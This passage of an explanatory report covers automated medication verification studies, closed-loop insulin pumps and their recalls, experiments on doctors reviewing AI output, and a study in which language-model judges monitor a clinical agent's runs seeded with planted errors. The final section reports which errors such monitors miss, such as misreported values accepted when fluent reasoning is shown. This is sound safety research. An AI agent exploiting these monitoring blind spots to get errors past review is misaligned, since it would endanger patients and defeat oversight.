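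The rules would have released 7,493 orders, of which pharmacists had accepted 7,388, or 98.6 percent. Software that released every order would have scored almost as well, because pharmacists accepted 98.0 percent of all orders. Pharmacists had stopped or changed 1.4 percent of the orders that passed the rules and 2.8 percent of those that failed, so the rules separated safer orders from riskier ones only modestly.

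Most of the 105 disagreements among the released orders look minor. The most common was a change to the schedule, and another 19 involved duplicates where the software kept one copy and the pharmacist kept the other. The team found no significant safety problem. But because they treated the pharmacist's decision as correct, they could not detect errors that both the pharmacist and the rules missed.

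The median review took ten seconds. At that rate, pharmacists would have needed about 20 hours to review the 7,388 orders, and probably more, since some orders take far longer than the median. A ten-second look at an order for a common laxative probably doesn't add much safety, and a hospital could reasonably spend those hours on more difficult orders.

#### Error rates after real releases

Two other studies examined orders that software had released in emergency departments. *Auto-verification Resulting in Medication Errors in the Emergency Department* (Ellison, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared random samples of released orders with samples that pharmacists had verified. AHRQ PSNet's *Retrospective review for medication dose errors in pediatric emergency department medication orders* (2020) summarises a year of orders in a children's emergency department, where 71 percent bypassed the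 pharmacist.

| Study | Orders | Errors when software released the order | Errors when a pharmacist verified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellison and colleagues | Adults' antibiotics and anticoagulants | 32 of 251 (12.7%) | 10 of 251 (4.0%) |
| Ellison and colleagues | Children's medications | 14 of 251 (5.6%) | 4 of 250 (1.6%) |
| AHRQ PSNet | Children's medications | 107 of 32,928 (0.3%) | Not compared |

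The rates differ by a factor of about 40, largely because the researchers looked for different things. Those in the year-long study searched for doses more than 20 percent outside the standard range and then read the charts for those doses. This search would have missed a normal dose of the wrong drug, so 0.3 percent is a minimum. None of the errors they found caused identifiable harm. Ellison and colleagues also considered whether the drug, frequency and reason for treatment were right. For adults, they chose antibiotics and anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots), which are harder to prescribe correctly than most drugs in an emergency department.

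Ellison and colleagues found about three times as many errors without a pharmacist, in both adults and children. The specific drugs differed between their groups, which could explain part of the gap. But an older study, AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of pharmacists on medication errors in an emergency department* (2008), also found that checking orders in advance reduced the likelihood of errors, by 66 percent.

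Pharmacists' records help show which orders they should keep reviewing. *Provider Safety Net* (2026) covers 162,279 orders for children in an emergency department. Pharmacists recorded an action beyond routine verification on 2.5 percent of them, most often a dose recommendation. Antibiotics and other antimicrobials made up 10.6 percent of orders but 41.3 percent of these actions. If each action concerned a different order, pharmacists intervened on about 10 percent of antimicrobial orders and under 2 percent of the rest. Vanderbilt's decision to keep pharmacist review for many antibiotic orders therefore looks sound, but exempting a whole emergency department looks harder to defend.

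### Matching a package and judging an order

Checking that a vial matches an order only requires comparing two pieces of data that the hospital already has. If the vial's barcode identifies vecuronium and the order specifies midazolam, software can detect the mismatch without any information about the patient. It can repeat this check thousands of times a day without becoming less accurate. The check fails mainly when somebody skips it, as the Rotterdam nurses often did, or when the equipment is missing.

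To judge whether the order is right, a pharmacist has to compare it with the patient's details. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* lists these as including kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other drugs. Some of this information may be missing or out of date. In the study by Ellison and colleagues, only 49 percent of adults and 18 percent of children with released orders had their kidney function assessed, and a rule can't adjust a dose for a kidney problem that nobody has measured. Even with complete information, two competent pharmacists may disagree about whether a drug's benefit justifies its risk.

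*The impact of transition to a digital hospital on medication errors* reports that the share of orders with a procedural or administrative error fell from 32.1 to 1.3 percent after a hospital replaced paper with electronic systems. The share with a therapeutic error barely changed, from 0.6 to 0.7 percent, but there were only about 30 such errors in each period, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Dosing errors fell from 32.3 to 14.0 percent, which suggests that software can take over part of the judgement as well as the procedural checks. For example, a rule can reject a dose outside the normal range even if it can't determine whether the patient needs the drug.

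Autonomous Pharmacy's *The Vision*, a promotional page, offers the prospect of "zero-error medication management" through automation. A hospital might get close to zero matching errors if staff scanned every package and every patient. It would be difficult even to establish that errors of judgement had reached zero, because the number found depends on how hard people look. In *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, pharmacists at a Chinese centre that prepares intravenous drugs rechecked prescriptions that software had already approved. They judged 0.24 percent improper under the usual arrangement, and 1.00 percent of a group of almost the same size under a new arrangement that gave pharmacists a larger role.

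## Insulin pumps that set their own dose

Hospitals mostly leave the choice of a dose to a doctor and a pharmacist, but many people with diabetes wear a pump that chooses insulin doses day and night without anyone approving each one. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause a seizure, loss of consciousness or death, while too little lets glucose rise and can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition. These pumps run a control algorithm, not a language model, but they are the strongest medical case for letting a machine act without approval.

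### How the loop works

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin. A pump delivers it under the skin as a slow background supply, called basal insulin, and as larger single doses, called boluses, which cover meals or bring down high blood sugar.

Automated insulin delivery adds a glucose sensor and an algorithm to the pump. The sensor sits under the skin and sends the pump a reading every few minutes. The algorithm uses recent readings to predict where glucose is heading, and it accounts for insulin still working from earlier doses. Control-IQ+, the algorithm in one widely used family of pumps, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID*. The algorithm then raises, lowers or suspends the background supply of insulin, and some systems add a correction bolus when glucose is too high. The cycle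 repeats with each new reading. MiniMed (2026) describes a new pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes, or 288 times a day.

The algorithm works within limits that people set beforehand. One system, twiist, starts from background rates and insulin sensitivities programmed for the patient, and a maximum rate caps the background supply. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that clinicians raise this cap so the pump can correct high glucose faster. A lower cap protects better against an overdose but leaves more high readings uncorrected. The patient and the clinician therefore approve the settings in advance and leave the individual doses to the software.

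### Meals, and what a fully closed loop removes

Most current systems are hybrids, in which the software adjusts the background supply of insulin and the user orders the doses for meals. Glucose can rise faster after a meal than insulin under the skin can bring it down, and a pump that waits for the rise responds late. So the user estimates the carbohydrate in the meal and orders a bolus before eating. Users also tell the system about exercise, which can make glucose fall.

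People often get the estimate wrong or forget the dose. Medtronic's *Study showed MiniMed™ 780G system achieved ADA-recommended time-in-range goals* (2026) cites research in which children and adolescents with automated pumps missed an average of 2.2 boluses a day. According to Medtronic, the label of every automated system still requires users to dose for meals.

*Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a fully closed-loop system, CamAPS HX, which needs no carbohydrate counting, pre-meal boluses or meal announcements. Users can press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to make the algorithm more or less aggressive, but the adolescents in the trial were told not to do so routinely.

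In October 2026, researchers led by Brynn Marks of the diabetes charity Breakthrough T1D published a definition of a fully closed loop. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, explains that a system must work without mandatory announcements and meet targets for glucose control and quality of life. For the lowest class, users must spend more than half their time between 70 and 140 mg/dL and less than 1 percent of it below 54, which is dangerously low. The highest class requires more than 90 percent in that range. The definition does not prescribe a technology, so a neural network and a simpler algorithm would have to meet the same requirements.

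### What the trials found

The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues ran the best-known trial, published as *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). They recruited patients at seven US university centres, according to ACP's *Closed-loop system offers better control than pump with sensor, six-month trial finds* (2019). The patients were 14 to 71 years old, HealthDay (2019) reports, and the researchers randomly assigned 112 to a hybrid closed loop and 56 to a pump with a glucose sensor but no closed loop.

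The review *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a six-month trial that all 168 participants finished. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 percent with the closed loop, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59 percent in the control group. The closed-loop group also spent less time with low glucose than the control group, so the improvement did not come from simply giving more insulin.

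This comparison is relevant to human approval because both groups had a pump and a sensor, but in the control group a person had to act on the readings, and that person was sometimes asleep, at work or tired of thinking about diabetes. The group using the algorithm had better results, although they still dosed for meals themselves.

Later studies found similar results. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials of the same family of algorithms and found that time in range rose by 11.75 percentage points, with similar gains by day and night, but no significant reduction in low glucose during the day. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* covers more than 9,000 users, whose time in range rose by over ten percentage points and stayed higher throughout the year. They kept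 the loop running for a median of 94 percent of the time. The analysis included only people with 12 consecutive months of use, so it provides little information about those who stopped using the system.

Severe harm is rare enough that most trials are too small to compare its rate between groups. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* summarises a trial of 102 children aged 2 to 6. There were two episodes of severe low glucose among the 68 children with a closed loop and one among the other 34. The rate was the same in both groups, but this is based on only three episodes. One child in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis.

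#### New groups of patients

Manufacturers have since tested the pumps in people excluded from the early trials. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Control-IQ+ for pregnant women with type 1 diabetes. Tandem Diabetes Care says the clearance was based on a randomised trial in which women using the system spent about three more hours a day in the tighter glucose range recommended for pregnancy.

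The FDA cleared the twiist pump in October 2026 for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. In the trial behind this decision, 307 adults used it for 13 weeks and their time in range rose from 57 to 73 percent. In *Sequel Presents Pivotal Trial of the twiist™ Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2026), Sequel Med Tech reports no severe low glucose and one case of ketoacidosis, which it says the device did not cause. The trial had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention that trial participants receive. However, Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found a gain in time in range of about 22 percentage points.

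#### Dosing without meal announcements

A small trial of the MiniMed Vivera algorithm measured what the user's announcements are worth. Twenty-four adults with type 1 diabetes spent three weeks announcing every meal, three weeks announcing none, and three weeks doing as they liked. Bellini gives the results:

| Meals announced | Time in range |
|---|---|
| All | 82.3% |
| None | 73.8% |
| At will | 76.7% |

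When participants stopped announcing meals, they spent about two hours less each day in the target glucose range. But dangerous lows did not become more common, with time below 54 mg/dL staying between 0.2 and 0.3 percent throughout. A safe system should fail this way when it lacks information. The participants already had well-controlled diabetes, so people with poorly controlled diabetes might do worse.

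An even smaller trial found almost no loss of glucose control without announcements. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes 16 adolescents at a residential camp who used open-source software for three days in each of three modes. Average time in range was between 79.9 and 83.3 percent in all three modes. The trial lasted only nine days, and the supervised camp was an easier setting than daily life.

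Insulet, another manufacturer, compared its next algorithm with its current one in 132 people. Among those aged 14 or over with type 1 diabetes, time in range was 77 percent with the new algorithm and 73 percent with the current one. Part of the gain may come from the new algorithm's lower glucose target (100 mg/dL rather than 110).

Fully closed loops have also helped much sicker patients. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports a trial in 26 adults on dialysis. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8 percent of the time with the loop and 37.7 percent with their usual treatment. One patient had a severe low during the closed-loop period, but the algorithm was not running then. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes the plan for a larger trial, which aims to follow 244 adults with type 2 diabetes for 26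 weeks.

### Failures of pumps, apps and sensors

In February 2024, Tandem released a new version of the iPhone app that displays information from its t:slim X2 pump and gives limited control over it. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* explains that the app could crash repeatedly, with the phone restarting it each time. The restarts caused so much Bluetooth traffic that the pump's battery could run down. The pump would then shut off and stop delivering insulin, even though nothing was wrong with the dosing algorithm. Tandem told customers in March to install an update. In August it warned that batteries might still be draining after the update, and released another.

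A later fault affected the safety feature that checks for blockages in the insulin line. Some Tandem Mobi pumps detected blockages that did not exist. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), the pump then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. A user who slept through the alarm would go without insulin. Waiting for a person to respond created the hazard, as it can when an urgent order sits in an approval queue.

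FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes a similar false alarm, in which software wrongly detected a pump motor failure. The error could stop insulin delivery and cut the pump's link to the sensor, according to Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction*.

Two defects in 2025 affected the dosing software. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) concerns gaps in the sensor's data. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of a gap, the software filled in the trend incorrectly and could give too much or too little insulin. The other defect could trigger an unexpected correction bolus in pumps paired with a particular sensor, according to PlainRecalls, a site that republishes recall records.

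| Fault | Effect on insulin | Devices | Reported harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App drained the pump's battery | Stopped | 85,863 | 224 injuries, no deaths | FDA |
| False blockage alarm | Suspended until the user responded | Not given | 1,248 serious injuries, no deaths | Newsroom America |
| False motor failure | Stopped | Over 17,700 | 4 serious injuries, no deaths | Fierce Biotech |
| Misread trend after a sensor gap | Too much or too little | 85 (Mobi only) | Not given | FDA |
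| Unexpected correction bolus | Too much | 122,958 | Not given | PlainRecalls |

All the injuries counted here followed interruptions in insulin delivery, not a wrong calculation by the algorithm. The dosing defects may also have caused injuries, but their records include no injury counts. Reports to a manufacturer cannot prove that the fault caused each injury, and they leave out unreported injuries.

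#### Sensors that read too low

The deaths in these notices involve a glucose sensor. In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave readings below the true glucose level. It traced the problem to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States. It had received reports of 736 severe events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all abroad. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and still seven deaths as of 7 January 2026.

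The FDA's notice describes the danger in terms of human decisions: a person who sees a falsely low reading may eat carbohydrate they don't need or skip insulin they do need. The notice gives no separate count for people with automated pumps. An algorithm would be vulnerable to the same error because it would withhold insulin in response to a falsely low reading. CamAPS HX used Libre 3 sensors in the adolescents' trial.

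Asking the user to approve each dose would have done little to prevent this, since the user would have seen the same wrong number. As with the antibiotic overdose at UCSF, a useful check draws on separate information. Abbott told users to test their blood with a meter whenever the sensor's reading did not match how they felt.

### Why automation works for insulin

Nobody can withdraw insulin once it is under the skin. A person can eat sugar to counter it, and the pump can stop giving more, but the insulin delivered keeps working for hours. Safety therefore depends on keeping each dose small and finding out quickly whether it was right.

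Suppose a patient needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour, and each extra unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL. The algorithm mistakenly doubles the rate. Every five minutes she receives an extra 0.083 units, so after half an hour she has had half a unit too much, enough to lower her glucose by about 25 mg/dL in total. If she started at 120, she would end up near 95, which is still in range. By then her readings should be falling faster than expected, and the algorithm can cut delivery. If the same mistake had been made in a single dose covering 12 hours, she would have received 12 extra units before anyone could react.

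Small dose adjustments protect the patient only while the sensor is accurate. If it reads too low, each new reading repeats the error, so the pump keeps giving too little insulin and the shortfall grows by the hour. Correction boluses are larger than background adjustments, so a wrong one leaves less room for recovery. A maximum dose helps when a bolus is too large, but not when the patient is getting too little insulin.

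The pump can also run without automation. When Tandem found the defect in how the pump handled sensor gaps, it told users to turn off the automation and continue with their programmed background rates, which was worse than a working loop but much better than no insulin. If the pump itself fails, users need the backup supplies that Tandem tells them to carry. Bainbridge's rule that a process should shut down automatically if stopping is simple and cheap applies to insulin only for short periods. A brief suspension can prevent dangerously low blood sugar, but a long one can cause ketoacidosis.

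All this depends on the user knowing what to do. In *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, a 2018 trial, participants had to complete a run-in period with the equipment and pass a competency assessment before the researchers assigned them to a group. Of the 102 people who began the run-in, 15 did not complete it successfully and one more left afterwards because of non-compliance, so the results describe people who could manage the devices. Users of a fully closed loop would have less arithmetic to do, but Isaacs expects that clinicians will still teach them how to recognise when insulin is no longer getting through the skin.

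The task is also unusually narrow, since the software controls one drug using one main measurement. Researchers can test it by running it for a few weeks and checking the sensor data. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes how developers planned to extend the automation in stages, first suspending insulin when glucose was low, then acting on predictions, then adjusting background insulin while the user handled meals. Each stage gave evidence about the next. Regulators can also examine the parts separately. Medtronic (2026) reports that the FDA cleared its dosing algorithm and its pump as two different types of device.

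The trials cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because the systems tested had nearly all of them. Frequent feedback and small doses are probably the most important, since they limit the damage from many kinds of error, including ones nobody anticipated.

### What a 90-day prescription lacks

Suppose an AI agent renews the prescription for the blood-pressure tablet from the earlier example for 90 days. In that time, an insulin pump working in five-minute steps would adjust the dose about 26,000 times, while the agent makes one decision that releases 90 doses. If the patient's kidneys have deteriorated and the tablet is now unsafe for her, the agent has no sensor to detect it. The problem may go unnoticed until her next blood test or until she feels ill.

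A more accurate language model would not fix this, because the task itself lacks the feedback, so a conventional program would face the same problem. But a language model may also have to interpret a patient's free-text answers and handle a formulary of many drugs, each with its own interactions and tests. A trial showing that it can safely renew one drug is little evidence that it can safely renew the others. Pump manufacturers similarly needed new evidence for use in pregnancy and type 2 diabetes. The patient has also probably had no training in spotting a bad renewal.

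The agent does have some advantages over the pump. Its operators can forbid it to change a dose, and the patient has usually taken the drug before without trouble. Many tablets are much less dangerous than insulin. The agent can also refer a decision to a doctor, and a patient with a week's supply left can safely wait a day for the answer.

That last advantage also weakens the case for removing the doctor. A doctor can review one renewal every three months, whereas nobody could approve 288 insulin adjustments a day. Automating renewals, as Utah is now trying, may still be worthwhile if doctors are scarce or patients run out of tablets while they wait. But the insulin trials don't show that this is safe, because they tested a system that could correct itself within minutes. Issuing 30 tablets instead of 90 would limit the effect of a wrong decision, but the next renewal would be no better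 informed unless someone had measured the patient's blood pressure or tested her kidneys in between.

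## Experiments on who catches an AI system's clinical errors

A doctor's review of an agent's orders helps patients only if the orders turn out better than they would have without it. Researchers have tested this by comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together, and by planting errors to see who notices them. Most experiments concern diagnosis or exam-style questions, and hardly any involve an agent that carries out orders. These experiments are still the most direct evidence on how well people check an AI system's clinical work.

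### Whether a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary.

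The first figure matters for a clinic whose doctors now work without AI, but the second is the more important one for a clinic that already has a capable AI system and is deciding whether a doctor must approve its output.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The combination did better than either alone when the person was better (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The person made the final decision in over 95 percent of the combinations, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling which of its answers to reject.

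Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

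Trials with doctors have mostly had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises this trial and two later ones, reports that access did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the later trials, physicians improved with AI but still didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

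In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study of skin disease, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered without help, then saw the answer from a system called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer it gave. The table compares this result with two examples from Vaccaro and colleagues.

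| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Questions about skin disease | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

This is a serious argument against routine approval, and it will get stronger as AI systems improve. But all of these figures count every mistake equally. If a doctor wrongly sends back five good renewals and stops one dangerous one, the system's accuracy falls, even though five patients have waited a day and one has avoided a lasting injury. For irreversible actions, it is more useful to measure how many of the worst errors a reviewer stops, which these averages don't show.

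### What happens when the advice is wrong

Doctors deferred to wrong machine output long before language models. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a starker result from an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

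| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. They were reading images for an experiment, and no patient depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

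A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. According to the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

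Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none, but another experiment suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy well below the level people reached unaided.

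Citations can make the problem worse. In the study of skin disease, the physicians also judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the cause may run partly the other way, since physicians already persuaded by an answer may read its sources more generously. Still, a reviewer who sees a confidently worded order with a reference attached is in a similar position to these physicians.

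*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help in a real-world trial. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show that they would have caught an error, because they may have paid the chatbot little attention.

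#### A second opinion from other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, tested a way to make doctors more alert. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

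The physicians with the extra cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The design can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the case-by-case rating. The rating seems the more likely cause, since it showed the physicians where to look, but it could also make them less alert to an error that all three models had missed.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

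Bainbridge worried that people who supervise a machine lose the skill they need to correct it. The best-known medical evidence for this is *Augmentation or erosion?*, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. It compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI, before and after they had begun using AI regularly to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors detected growths in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 percent).

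A drop of six points would matter to patients, because missed growths can become cancer. But the researchers observed two periods without assigning anyone to use AI or go without it. The patients and the doctors' workload may have differed between the periods. Once AI was available, doctors may also have used it for the patients most likely to have growths and examined the others without it. Any of these could lower the detection rate even if the doctors had lost no skill.

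*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors as they performed colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

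| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. This is better evidence than the earlier study, but it isn't conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from about 28 to 23 percent, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported. Most of the doctors also did only about 100 examinations with AI, and skills may fade only after years of reliance on it.

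Neither study is about prescribing. A doctor who approves renewals all day still reads drug names and doses, but may never work out a treatment plan from scratch. Nobody appears to have measured how that affects the doctor's judgement.

### AI as the checker

The roles can also be reversed, so that a person decides and the AI looks for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that works this way. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. The tool runs in the background as the clinician fills in the record and sends each section to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green mark means it has found no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change anything.

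*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda had randomly split the clinicians at each clinic into the two groups. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from rated a random sample of 5,666 visit records. They found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, or about one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits.

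OpenAI funded this study and selected the physicians who rated the visits, and its employees co-wrote the paper and took part in the analysis. The ratings also relied on the clinicians' notes, which AI Consult had prompted them to improve, so some of the apparent reduction in errors may reflect fuller notes about the same care. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

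In the study's first month, clinicians who saw the tool's red alerts left almost as many of the flagged problems uncorrected as clinicians who never saw them. For clinicians without access, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Penda reviewed the alerts and judged most of them good. It then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell substantially.

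#### The randomised trial

A later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, though some Penda staff were again among the authors.

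Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the 4,654 in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI but was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A panel of experts rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better. Based on the two studies, AI Consult probably improves what clinicians write down and may slightly improve patients' health.

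The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice safe and appropriate in 918 and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Much as at UCSF, the alerts identified real problems that clinicians often didn't act on. This trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, which may be one reason its results were weaker than the first study's.

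Treatment failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, and Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so there was less room to improve. Detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths might require a trial with more than 100,000 patients.

### Language models that check an agent's actions

If people are unreliable reviewers, a second language model might replace them. Ghafouri (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* by planting errors in an agent's work. The study used MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system with 100 de-identified patients and 300 physician-written tasks, such as checking a potassium level and ordering a supplement if it is low. Ghafouri added 15 tasks involving potassium or magnesium.

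Two AI agents attempted the tasks. Ghafouri kept only runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter set of fixed rules, and added scripted runs where the agents had produced too few good ones, for a total of 193 correct runs. Ghafouri then made 416 copies of these runs and put exactly one error into each, for example by multiplying a dose by ten, deleting a required blood test or substituting another patient's number. If the agent's final message mentioned the altered dose, Ghafouri changed the message to match so the inconsistency wouldn't reveal the error.

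Six language models then judged each run separately. Ghafouri scored each model by subtracting the share of correct runs it flagged from the share of faulty runs it flagged. A model that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

#### What the models missed

The information the models received mattered more than Ghafouri's instructions to them. Given only the task and the agent's final answer, they scored about zero and flagged 56 percent of the correct runs. When they also received the agent's actions, its stated reasoning and the record system's replies, their average score rose to 0.75 and false alarms fell to 6 percent. The reasoning did not help overall, and it made the models worse at detecting values the agent had misreported from the record, perhaps because a fluent explanation makes a model more likely to accept a claim, much as a citation does with a physician.

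The fixed rules and the models tended to miss different errors:

| Planted error | Number | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by a majority of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required test skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
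| Action reported but not done | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority vote caught 97 percent. Adding more models helped much less because they mostly missed the same errors. Six models together scored about 0.85, against 0.81 for the best one alone. In 9 of 40 wrong verdicts that Ghafouri read, the model had written that the agent's value contradicted the record but still labeled the run safe.

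Medical training didn't help either. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma model, failed to flag four of the nine tenfold overdoses. The other models and the fixed rules flagged all nine.

#### Whether a model could replace the human checker

The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether a model is better or worse than a doctor at catching errors. It suggests that rules plus a model could catch many errors before a person looks, including wrong-patient and wrong-dose errors that a tired person might miss.

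The 97 percent figure is probably optimistic for real hospitals. Each flawed run contained one error of a kind chosen in advance, and the tasks were short. Every correct run had to pass the fixed rules before it entered the study, so the study doesn't measure how often those rules would block a good order in practice. But the six judges were open-weight models from 2025, and newer models may do better.

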